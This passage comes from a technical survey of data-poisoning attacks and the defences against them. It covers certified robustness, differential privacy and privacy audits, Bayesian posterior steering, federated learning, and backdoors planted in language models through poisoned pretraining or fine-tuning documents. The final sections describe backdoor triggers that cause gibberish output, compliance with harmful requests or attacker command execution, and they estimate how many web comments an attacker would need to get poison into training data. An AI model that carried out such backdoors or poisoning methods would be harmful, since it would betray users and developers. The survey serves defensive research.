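If bags of 100 are drawn from 10,000 records, 100 of which are poisoned, about 63% of the bags contain at least one poisoned record. If the attacker can change those records without limit, τ is 0.63, and even a unanimous vote has no certificate. If each change is at most one standard deviation of the noise, τ falls to 0.29, and a lead of 58 percentage points is enough for a certificate.

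Rose and Oprea tested the framework on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two-class versions of both, training 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and the certificate covers. On the task of telling 1s from 7s, certified accuracy against a backdoor attack stayed above 45% with 2% of the training images (about 260) poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise to the whole dataset without subsampling certified almost no test images when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned.

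That is a clear improvement on the earlier method, but 45% is low for a two-class task. A classifier that always answered "1" would be right on about half the images, and no poisoning could change its answers. The certificate also covered only changes up to a distance of 1 in each training image and in the test image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of that size. For plain data poisoning on MNIST, the certificate for changes up to a distance of 2 was hardly better than the one for unlimited changes.

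Adding noise to the labels let the certificates cover more poisoned records on the two-class tasks, up to 3.5% for distinguishing 1 from 7, but did not help with ten classes. Rose and Oprea explain that a label is the only signal of what the model should learn, so corrupting it is especially harmful.

### Bounding the parameters directly

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies one ordinary training run, without adding noise or training an ensemble. The method follows the training algorithm step by step and computes, for each parameter, a range containing every value an attacker could produce. If all the models within these ranges give the same prediction, no permitted attack can change it. The attacker may know the data, the architecture and the starting parameters, and may alter, remove or substitute up to n records, depending on the threat model.

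At each step, the method computes a range for every record's gradient. For each parameter, it adds up the n largest changes that poisoned records could make and widens the parameter's range accordingly. This usually less than doubles the training time, but the ranges can become much wider than necessary because the method assumes that the attacker achieves the worst case for all parameters at once, even though the n worst records for one parameter are usually not the worst for another.

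The errors also build up over time. Suppose an analyst estimates a mean by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, using all 100 records at every step, and an attacker can move one record by at most 1. The attacker can never move the estimate by more than 0.01. But the method treats the parameter and its gradient as if they could vary independently, so it doesn't account for the gradient pulling a high estimate back down. After 50 steps, the computed range extends 1.16 to each side, more than 100 times the true limit. Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data, and that bounds are looser for classification with many classes.

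They also express the whole training run as a mixed-integer optimisation problem, which tracks these dependencies and gives much tighter bounds. Solving such problems is NP-hard in general, and the formulation needs a copy of the parameters for every training step, so it can serve as an accurate check for small models but is impractical for large ones.

### Order-√m changes can be enough to make a learner fail

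All certificates face a limit that comes from ordinary sampling variation. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, consider a deterministic learner that trains on m independent examples and misclassifies a particular target with probability e over the random choice of examples. They prove that an attacker who replaces at most

√(m · log(1/(eγ)))

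examples can raise this probability to at least 1 − γ. All the replacements have correct labels. For an initial error probability of 1% and γ = 1%, the budget is about 300 examples out of 10,000 or 3,000 out of a million. As a share of the dataset, it falls from 3% to 0.3%.

Coin tosses show why. A million fair tosses produce more than 501,163 heads about 1% of the time. A typical run has about 500,000 heads, so changing some 1,200 tosses can turn it into one of these rare runs. Similarly, if 1% of random training sets cause a mistake on the target, nearly every other training set is within a few multiples of √m changes of one that does, and the attacker only has to make those changes.

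The theorem shows that such a set of replacements exists but gives no practical way to find it. The attacker must know the whole training set and the target, and may need to search an enormous number of possible datasets. The result also allows replacements of any size, so it does not directly apply to certificates that limit the change to each record.

For a randomised learner, Mahloujifar and colleagues' argument still applies if failure is defined as a property of the training set, such as giving the learner a probability above one half of misclassifying the target. This is consistent with differential privacy. Suppose a learner has ε = 0.001, δ = 0 and m = 1,000,000 training records, and misclassifies the target with probability at most 1% on most training sets. By group privacy, an attacker starting from one of those sets must change at least 3,900 records to raise that probability above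 one half. If one in a million training sets failed, nearly all training sets would be within 3,900 changes of a failing one, so failing sets must be rarer than that. A learner can withstand changes to several times √m records only if failing training sets almost never arise by chance.

### Converting robust estimators into private ones

Differential privacy and robustness to poisoning imply each other to some extent. Privacy implies robustness through group privacy. If an ε-differentially private estimator misses the true value by more than some tolerance with probability b on clean data, then after k records change it does so with probability at most e^(kε) b. With ε = 0.1 and b equal to one in a million, the estimator still succeeds at least about 98% of the time after 100 poisoned records. With b = 1%, the bound for 100 records exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

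For the other direction, let the score of a value θ be the smallest number of records that someone must change to bring a robust estimate within a distance r of θ. The analyst then draws θ with a density proportional to

exp(−ε · score/2)

Changing one record changes every score by at most 1, so the exponent changes by at most ε/2. The draw is therefore ε-differentially private for every dataset, as with a bounded log-likelihood.

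The draw is accurate only if the original estimator withstands enough changes. There are many more values far from the estimate than close to it, so the distant ones need high scores to keep their total probability small. If θ has d components and its possible range is W times as wide as r in each direction, keeping that probability below b requires an estimator that withstands about

(2/ε) · (d log W + log(1/b))

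changed records. For ε = 0.1, W = 1,000 and b = 1%, this is about 230 records in one dimension and 13,900 in 100 dimensions. The first number is realistic for a dataset of 10,000, but the second is larger than the dataset.

Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, show that a conversion of this kind is close to optimal for low-dimensional estimation tasks, where the best error under ε-differential privacy is essentially the best error achievable when an adversary corrupts about 1/ε records. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, obtain nearly optimal private estimators for harder problems, including the mean and covariance of high-dimensional Gaussian data. Calculating the scores can require a search over all possible changes to the dataset, but their algorithms for these Gaussian problems run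 in polynomial time.

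## Experiments with poisoning attacks

Attackers in experiments have moved Bayesian posteriors by several standard deviations using only deletions and copies of genuine records. A cap on each record's influence would have blocked one of these attacks, but it does little against an attacker who uses many ordinary records. Experiments on differentially private learners show more protection than the theorems guarantee when the analyst enforces the limits, but much less when the attacker's own device is supposed to enforce them.

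### Steering a posterior with genuine records

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study an attacker who knows the data, the likelihood and the prior. The analyst doesn't suspect an attack. The attacker gives each record xᵢ a whole-number weight wᵢ, where 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it alone and 2 duplicates it. The analyst then computes the posterior

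π_w(θ) ∝ π₀(θ) · f(x₁; θ)^w₁ ⋯ f(xₙ; θ)^wₙ

The attacker also chooses a target distribution π_A, usually the true posterior with one coefficient moved, and looks for the weights that bring π_w closest to it. Carreau and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_A/π_w) under π_A. To keep the attack inconspicuous, the attacker keeps the total number of deletions and extra copies within a budget B and limits the number of copies of any one record.

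If the weights could be fractions, this would be a convex problem, so gradient descent would not get stuck in a poor local solution. The gradient for record i is

(average of log f(xᵢ; θ) under π_w) − (average of log f(xᵢ; θ) under π_A)

A positive value means that the record fits the current posterior better than it fits the target, so the attacker should reduce its weight. If the value is negative, the attacker should add a copy of the record. The attacker can estimate these averages using only samples from the two distributions. One version of the attack solves the fractional problem and rounds the answer, while another changes one record at a time and recalculates the gradient after each change.

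In a simulated regression with 100 records, the true slope was 0.3 and the attacker wanted the analyst to find a slope of 0. Changing 20 records made the posterior overlap substantially with the target, and changing 30 made the two means almost identical.

The next test used 404 records of house prices in Boston, with 13 explanatory variables and a horseshoe prior. The attacker tried to hide the effect of the number of rooms on price. With 30 changes, about 7% of the data, the posterior mean of the coefficient for rooms fell from 3.2 to 0.8, while most of the other coefficients hardly moved. The attack deleted records of expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few.

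The attacker did not need to know the analyst's prior. When Carreau and colleagues planned the same attack for a different, vague prior, it lowered the coefficient to 0.57. A strong prior did help the analyst. With a prior centred on 3 and a variance of 0.01, the coefficient stayed between 1.4 and 1.6 under attack. But that prior happened to be centred close to the right answer, and a strong prior centred elsewhere would itself have caused an error.

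The attack with the fewest changes relative to the size of the dataset was on a trial of microcredit in Mexico with 16,560 businesses. On the original data, the estimated effect of credit on profit was −4.71 with a posterior standard deviation of 6.02, so the data gave no reason to expand the programme. After 20 changes, or 0.12% of the records, the estimate was 6.28 with a 95% credible interval from 0.02 to 12.43. An official who looked only at whether the interval included zero would then have decided to expand the programme.

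### From posteriors to decisions

An attacker rarely cares about the whole posterior. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, therefore let the attacker name only the quantities that matter, such as the mean of one coefficient. If h(θ) is such a quantity, its posterior mean changes with the weight of record i at the rate

Cov(h(θ), log f(xᵢ; θ))

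where the covariance is taken over the current posterior. A record that fits well at large values of h pulls the mean up, so an attacker who wants a lower mean deletes it.

Decisions also depend on posterior means. An analyst who maximises expected utility chooses action 1 over action 2 if the posterior mean of the utility of action 1 minus that of action 2 is positive. The attacker only has to push that mean below zero to reverse the decision.

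Naveiro and colleagues applied this to radon measurements from 919 homes in the 85 counties of Minnesota. A regulator must decide whether to order remedial work costing 2,000 for a new home in Lake County. On the original data, the expected health cost of doing nothing was 2,188, so the regulator would order the work. The attacker could delete homes from the data, except those in Lake County. Deleting seven homes in five counties reduced the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. Deleting six only made the two costs equal.

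Deleting records from other counties could affect the prediction for Lake County because the model shares information between counties. The deletions lowered both the predicted radon level in Lake County and the estimated spread between homes, which made very high readings look less likely. Seven deletions were enough to change the decision partly because Naveiro and colleagues picked a county where the original decision was close. Changing the decision for a county with an expected health cost of 4,000 would have taken many more.

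The other example with real data uses 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. Frequently flooded sites contained more zinc, with a coefficient of 0.42 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.66). A developer who wanted to build there might want to hide this association. Deleting 20 sites, or 13% of the data, reduced the coefficient to 0.05 (interval −0.21 to 0.30).

Naveiro and colleagues also scored each site by how strongly it supported an effect of flooding and deleted the 20 with the highest scores. The median was then 0.27, and the interval still excluded zero. Only eight of these sites were among the 20 that the better attack chose, so an analyst who inspected the most suspicious-looking records would have missed the other 12.

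### A cap does little against many typical records

Both studies attacked ordinary likelihoods, so they don't test the contaminated likelihood directly. A rough calculation can show where it would have helped.

For a posterior concentrated around one peak, deleting a record moves the mean by approximately the posterior variance times the record's pull. The variance is about 1/(nI), where I is the information per record. Dividing a pull by √I gives a standardised pull, whose average square over the dataset is 1. Deleting k records then moves the posterior mean by about

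k · (average standardised pull) / √n

posterior standard deviations, and adding copies moves it the other way. Under the contaminated likelihood with a Cauchy g and p = 0.1, the standardised pull never exceeds about 2.2. The formula also works backwards, from the movement in an experiment to the average pull of the records that the attacker used. The results are approximate, especially where the attacker changed a large share of the data.

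| Experiment | Records changed | Movement in posterior standard deviations | Average standardised pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated slope (Carreau and colleagues) | 30 of 100 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Zinc and flooding (Naveiro and colleagues) | 20 of 152 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Microcredit (Carreau and colleagues) | 20 of 16,560 | 1.8 | 12 |

The microcredit attack must have relied on extreme records, about a dozen standard deviations out on average. Most business profits are small, but a few are enormous. If each record's pull had been capped at 2.2, twenty records could have moved the estimate by only about a third of a standard deviation. A heavy-tailed likelihood would probably have stopped this attack, but it would also have changed what the model estimates. If a few very large businesses account for most of the effect on average profit, a model that discounts them no longer estimates that average.

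In the other two experiments, the average pull was already below the cap, so the attacker could have achieved much the same result against a model with a heavy-tailed likelihood. The Gaussian–Cauchy example gives a cleaner comparison. Suppose an attacker can delete 100 of 10,000 records.

| Records deleted | Movement, plain Gaussian | Movement, contaminated likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
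| 100 with values near 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The 100 with the strongest pull | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Movements are again measured in posterior standard deviations. For records near 1, the cap makes no difference, because the contaminated likelihood treats them as almost certainly genuine and gives them nearly their full weight. Giving them less weight would lose the information they carry. Even for the most influential records, the cap reduces the movement by only a fifth. The attack is powerful because the attacker chooses 100 records whose effects are all in the same direction, whereas the effects of 100 random records largely cancel out.

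The variety in the data matters more here than the shape of the likelihood. Carreau and colleagues varied the noise in their simulated regression while keeping the attack budget at 10 of 100 records. When the noise was very low, the attack had almost no effect, because all the records implied nearly the same slope and deleting some of them barely changed the estimate. With a noise standard deviation of 1, an attack with the same budget reduced the slope from 0.3 to about 0.05.

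An attacker can also distort the analyst's confidence. In the simulated data, changing 25 of the 100 records doubled the posterior standard deviation of the slope. The attack mostly deleted records with extreme values of the explanatory variable, which give the most information about the slope. A limit on covariates does not prevent this, because the deleted records are genuine and lie within the limit.

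Removing exact duplicates would stop the copying but not the deletions. Carreau and colleagues point out that deletion is also far harder to detect, because the remaining dataset contains nothing false.

### Early attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues tested their group-privacy theorem in 2019 by attacking two older kinds of private learner. Output perturbation trains a model normally, then adds noise to its parameters. Objective perturbation adds a random linear term to the loss before training. The researchers applied both methods to logistic and ridge regression.

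As in the theorem, the attacker knew everything except the noise. In the classification tasks, the attacker could change the features of k records but not their labels, and the changed features had to stay within the same size limit as those of other records. The attack first selected the k most promising records and then adjusted them by gradient descent, averaging over many possible draws of the noise.

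One experiment used 317 records, each a point in a plane, and ε = 0.1. The attacker tried to bring the learned parameters close to a target, and success was measured by half the squared distance between them. This averaged 3.43 when the attacker altered 10 records and 1.20 when the attacker altered all 317. In a second task, the attacker tried to increase the model's loss on a test set. Altering 10 records produced an average loss of 0.60, still below the 0.69 of a model that gives every answer a probability of one half. Altering all the records raised the loss to 1.79. The attacks became steadily more effective as the number of altered records increased from 20 to 100.

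The attacks also worked on real data. In a dataset of 310 orthopaedic patients, the attacker aimed to make a classifier with ε = 0.1 label ten similar patients with spinal abnormalities as normal, and succeeded against both kinds of learner. In a dataset of 1,598 red wines, the attacker altered 100 records (6.3%) to make a model with ε = 1 give a poor wine a high score. This reduced the attacker's cost considerably.

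Still, the attacks fell well short of what the theorem allows. At ε = 0.1, the theorem allows an attacker to divide the cost by 22,000 with 100 records and by more than 10¹³ with 317. Ma and colleagues suggest that better attacks may exist, or that the bound may be loose because it does not account for how the learner works.

Ma and colleagues' results support the second explanation for the attack on the parameters. Ordinary logistic regression on the fully poisoned points gave the parameters (2.21, 0.04), against a target of (2.6, 0). That model's cost is only 0.08, while the private learner's average cost on the same data was 1.08. Nearly all of the difference presumably comes from the learner's noise, which scatters the parameters around the attacker's target just as it scatters them around the right answer. No choice of records could remove that noise entirely. This also fits their finding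 that the attacks came closer to the bound as they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5, which reduced the noise.

Some of the extra protection therefore comes from the learner being inaccurate even without an attack. Noise makes it harder for an attacker to set the parameters precisely and for the analyst to estimate them.

### Clipping limits the damage, and noise limits its certainty

Clipping and noise in DP-SGD protect against different things. Suppose an analyst estimates a mean from 1,000 standard Gaussian records, and an attacker replaces ten of them with the value 1,010. The attack moves an ordinary average by about 10, but it moves an estimate computed with gradients clipped at 1 by only about 0.015.

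Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the clipped estimate does not reduce the average damage, since the attacker still moves the estimate by 0.015 on average. The noise does change the attacker's chance of pushing the result past a particular threshold. If the clean estimate is 0 and a decision depends on whether the result exceeds 0.0075, the attack raises the probability of exceeding it from 0 to 100% without noise, but only from 44% to 56% with noise. The formal guarantee needs the noise because it must cover every possible outcome, including whether the result exceeds such a threshold.

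Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested DP-SGD against a range of poisoning attacks in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They observed that poisoned records tended to produce larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. DP-SGD made models more robust to attacks on overall accuracy, even with settings that gave no meaningful privacy guarantee. It also raised the number of records an attacker needed for targeted attacks. One strong attack on accuracy still succeeded, although Hong and colleagues considered it unrealistic.

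The privacy theorem cannot explain protection that persists when ε is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Clipping probably explains it, because the poisoned records have large gradients. If so, the protection depends on how the attacker behaves. An attacker can design records with gradients of ordinary length, which clipping does not shrink, and can try to point those gradients in a direction where few genuine records offset them.

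### Audits use poison to measure ε

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) uses poisoning attacks to find a lower bound on ε, which complements the upper bound given by a proof. The audit obtains this bound by finding an outcome whose probability changes when a few records change.

The auditor trains many models on a dataset and many more on the same dataset with k poisoned records, then picks an outcome, such as a low loss on a poisoned input. Let a be the outcome's probability with the poison and b its probability without it. If the learner satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, group privacy requires a ≤ e^(kε) b, so

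ε ≥ log(a/b) / k

The auditor has only estimates of a and b, and must allow for chance by using the lower end of a confidence interval for a and the upper end for b. Suppose the outcome occurs in all 1,000 models with one poisoned record and in none of the 1,000 without it. The 95% confidence limits are then 0.9963 and 0.0037, and the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least 5.6. No result from this number of models could give a higher bound. With eight poisoned records, the same counts give only ε ≥ 0.7.

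Ordinary backdoor attacks are a weak audit of DP-SGD because clipping shrinks the poisoned records' gradients. Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed poisoned records that lie in the direction in which the genuine data vary least, where even a clipped gradient stands out. On image and purchase data, the privacy loss they measured came within roughly a factor of ten of the proved bounds. Drawing the starting parameters at random for each model made the poison harder to detect than using the same ones every time.

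An audit may measure a smaller ε than the proved one because the proof is loose, the attack is weak, or the auditor has less access than the proof assumes. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) separated these causes in *Adversary Instantiation* by giving the auditor more power step by step. An auditor who saw only the finished model and used ordinary data measured an ε far below the proved value. One who could choose the dataset and insert gradients directly during training measured an ε close to it. The standard analysis of DP-SGD is therefore nearly exact for the attacker it describes, who sees every training step.

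*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) obtained nearly exact estimates of privacy loss on natural datasets with only two training runs, as long as the auditor could see every update. Such an auditor gets one measurement per training step instead of one per model.

Later work also narrowed the gap for auditors who see only the final model. The proof holds for any starting parameters, so Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, chose the ones that made an inserted record easiest to detect. For a proved ε of 10, they measured 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. When they trained on samples of only 1,000 images, the values rose to 7.21 and 6.95.

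A low measured ε is weak evidence of safety because a better attack may raise it. The audits above gave larger and larger values for the same algorithm. But a measured value above the proved one means that either the proof or the code is wrong. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used such a measurement to show that a published implementation of a private learning algorithm did not satisfy its stated guarantee.

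An audit also measures the wrong outcome for someone worried about poisoning. The auditor looks for whatever changes most, which is usually the model's behaviour on the poisoned record itself. It may be easy to tell that a model was trained on one strange picture, even though the model classifies all other pictures as before. A high measured ε therefore shows that one record can leave a visible trace, without showing that the record can do harm.

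### Local privacy lets attackers skip the noise

In all these experiments, a trusted analyst did the clipping and added the noise. Under local differential privacy, each person's device does both steps before sending anything, and an attacker who controls the device can skip them.

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies poisoning attacks in federated learning. In each round, a server sends the current model to many clients, who train it on their own data and return their parameters for the server to average. In one of the paper's three protocols, honest clients run DP-SGD on their own records. A compromised client can skip both the clipping and the noise, and can reverse the sign of the loss so that training makes the model worse. The protocol does not restrict the parameters that a client may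 upload.

An attacker who knows the number of clients can go further. Suppose there are 100 clients, one of them compromised, and the attacker expects the other 99 to return an average of 2 for some parameter. To make the overall average −5, the compromised client sends

100 × (−5) − 99 × 2 = −698

The server can easily spot extreme values in an upload. Robust averaging rules discard the largest and smallest values of each parameter, or keep only uploads that are close to one another. Wang, Tong and colleagues therefore constrain the attack so that the poisoned uploads pass these rules. They report that the adapted attacks could still degrade the model significantly in tests on three datasets and two kinds of neural network.

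Another of the protocols accepts only two values per parameter, which leaves no room for a number like −698. If an honest client's parameter w lies between c − r and c + r, the client sends one of the two values

c ± r · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to w. The factor after r corrects for the randomness. Without it, all averages would shrink towards c. It is 1.01 for ε = 5, 2.2 for ε = 1 and 20 for ε = 0.1.

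An honest client's report is large but mostly noise. A compromised client can send the upper value every time, and the server cannot detect this because honest clients also send it about half the time. Suppose 100,000 clients take part, c is 0, r is 1, ε is 0.1, and the true average is 0. If 1% of the clients lie about their parameter but otherwise follow the protocol, they can move the average by 0.01, which is well below the noise's standard deviation of 0.06. If they skip the random choice and always send the upper value, they move it by 0.2. The correction makes their reports 20 times as powerful, and stronger privacy increases this factor.

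Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2021) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that this weakness affects every locally private protocol in which each person sends a single report without further interaction. When ε is small or there are many possible inputs, an attacker who controls a small share of the users can completely hide the distribution of everyone else's data. Protocols that are equally accurate with honest users can differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation, so an analyst who must use local privacy can still choose a more resistant one.

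The local guarantee still holds under attack. It limits how much an honest person's report reveals, but not how much a dishonest person can change the total. The central guarantee limits both, because in the central setting the analyst processes every record in the same way.

### Poison that exposes other people's records

Poisoning can also compromise privacy. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker who adds records to a training set can make the model reveal more about other people's records. For example, an attacker who wants to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, which is called membership inference, can add several copies of that record with a wrong label. The model learns the wrong label if the genuine record is absent, but if it is present, it contradicts the copies and noticeably changes the model's confidence.

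Poisoning less than 0.1% of the training set made such inferences 10 to 100 times more successful. The attacks also helped extract secrets from language models and infer missing attributes of a person's record.

Under ordinary differential privacy, poisoned records cannot raise the victim's privacy loss above the stated ε, because neighbouring datasets may share any number of such records. Auditors can also add poisoned records to bring the measured privacy loss closer to that limit.

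A guarantee for random data does not provide this assurance. If an attacker contributed enough records to create the earlier tie between −5 and 5, a single posterior sample under the contaminated likelihood would reveal with more than 99% accuracy which of the two values the victim's record had.

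## Evidence from large trained models

A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or fragments of words), although they are a minute part of its training data. Differentially private training limits the influence of any one sequence of tokens at this scale, but the limit weakens as an attacker contributes more sequences and becomes useless long before there are a few hundred.

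### 250 poisoned documents at every tested size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. At that ratio, the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

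Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output (how hard the text is to predict) with and without the trigger. Text was visibly damaged when perplexity increased by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

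The 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poisoned share fell more than 20-fold without weakening the attack.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a second behaviour, switching from English to German, when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model. The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In that experiment, poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

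The pretraining experiments tested only simple behaviours, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The study also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training, although further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

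### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of poisoned records by clean ones. The theory of posterior sampling also suggests that this dilution may have little effect, because clean records contain no information about what should follow a trigger that never occurs in them.

Suppose a regression predicts an outcome as θt plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, where t is 1 if a record contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. Every genuine record has t = 0, so its likelihood does not depend on θ. With a standard Gaussian prior, k poisoned records with t = 1 and an outcome of 2 give a posterior mean of

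2k/(k + 1)

This is 1 for one poisoned record and 1.6 for four, whether the dataset contains a thousand genuine records or a trillion. The poisoned records respect the limit of 1 on covariates, and an outcome of 2 is too ordinary for a heavy-tailed likelihood to discount. Theorem 4 excludes this case by assuming that different parameters produce distinguishable data. The argument for one chosen record fails too, because the genuine records do not concentrate the posterior for θ. (A language model has no separate parameter for each trigger, so the example explains only why the amount of clean data may not matter, and not why the attack took more than 100 documents.)

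Poison that damages a model's general quality does have to compete with clean data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) randomly corrupted a controlled share r of the training tokens, using larger shares than backdoor studies do. Perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of r, with an exponent that varied with model size and training time. They prove that if the training loss varies smoothly with r around a well-defined optimum, the damage should generally grow like r², so halving the share quarters the damage. They propose that rare but informative examples in heavy-tailed data could explain why the measured exponents were not whole numbers.

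An evaluation of general quality can therefore miss a backdoor, because the backdoor appears only on inputs that the evaluation does not contain. The backdoor also depends on the number of poisoned records, whereas damage to general quality depends on their share of the training data, which may be tiny.

### A harder behaviour needs more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent issue a command that runs the attacker's code. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that issue commands on a computer.

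With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of the test prompts. When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, this share was 92.7% for one kind of trigger and 10.5% for another. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests.

These results don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues, who measured a simpler behaviour before any later training, but they show that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents alone determines the outcome for complex behaviours. With one kind of trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents produced a success rate of 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on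 100 billion. Each figure comes from a single run, and Xinyan Hu and colleagues attribute the irregular results at low poisoning rates to chance.

An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that text posted as a comment on a web page has a 0.13% chance of surviving collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 pages to insert 250 poisoned documents. Allowing for a lower chance of survival, they give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automated commenting.

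### VaultGemma and the unit it protects

Google's VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model pretrained entirely with DP-SGD, which clips gradients and adds noise. In September 2025 its developers described it as the largest open model trained this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025), the technical report, states that the model satisfies differential privacy with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Neighbouring datasets are identical except for one sequence, which is blank in one of them.

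A sequence does not correspond to a document or a person. The developers packed short documents together and split long ones into several sequences. Their data mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the consequence in Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*. If a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model has essentially not learned it, because its answers are statistically similar to those of a model not trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally provide it. Developers want this for common knowledge, but it also lets an attacker teach the model something by repeating it across many sequences.

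### What ε = 2 allows an attacker with several sequences

Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 0.1% risk of some harmful outcome, such as containing a working backdoor. Each additional poisoned sequence multiplies the limit on this risk by e² ≈ 7.4. Group privacy therefore limits the risk to 0.74% for one sequence, 5.5% for two and 40% for three. For four, the product is 298%, which is not a useful limit because no risk can exceed 100%. Applying the inequality to the opposite outcome limits the risk to 99.97%, which is only slightly more informative. The contribution of δ is negligible at these numbers.

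These figures apply when the poisoned sequence fills a blank. Overwriting a genuine sequence counts as two steps, so the limit is 5.5% for one overwritten sequence, and there is no limit for two.

The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study average 1,680 tokens. A document that long spans two or three sequences if it starts at a random point within one, so VaultGemma's simple group bound covers roughly one such document. Packed end to end, all 250 documents would fill about 410 sequences. For group privacy to keep a 0.1% risk below 1% when 410 sequences are poisoned, ε would have to be at most 0.0056, about 350 times smaller than VaultGemma's.

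A calculation from the whole privacy profile is more favourable. VaultGemma's batches contained on average 518,000 of about 12.7 billion sequences, so the chance q that a particular sequence was in a given batch was about 0.00004. Over the 100,000 training steps T, the model used each sequence about four times. The noise had a standard deviation of σ = 0.614 clipping lengths. A standard approximation treats the effect of k added sequences as a shift of a Gaussian variable by kμ standard deviations, where

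μ = q · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) ≈ 0.047

If an outcome has a probability of 0.1%, adding k sequences can raise that probability to at most about Φ(0.047k − 3.09), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and Φ(−3.09) ≈ 0.1%.

| Poisoned sequences added | Limit from group privacy | Approximate limit from the whole profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.16% |
| 4 | none | 0.18% |
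| 20 | none | 1.6% |
| 50 | none | 23% |
| 100 | none | 94% |

The right-hand column is an estimate from the published settings, not a certificate. It suggests that VaultGemma's training limits an attacker with a few dozen sequences, many more than three, but does not limit an attacker with the 410 sequences of the 250-document attack.

Souly and colleagues did not test private training, so the attack may not succeed against VaultGemma. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that private training resists repetition better than the theorem guarantees. They trained GPT-2, a small older model, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places. At ε = 13 or less, the model learned none of these facts, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13, the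 theorem does not usefully limit the influence of even one record, since e¹³ is about 440,000.

As with the older private learners, this protection reduces accuracy. The result may not hold for VaultGemma, because averaging over half a million sequences per batch leaves much less noise in each step.

### A larger unit helps only if it matches the attacker

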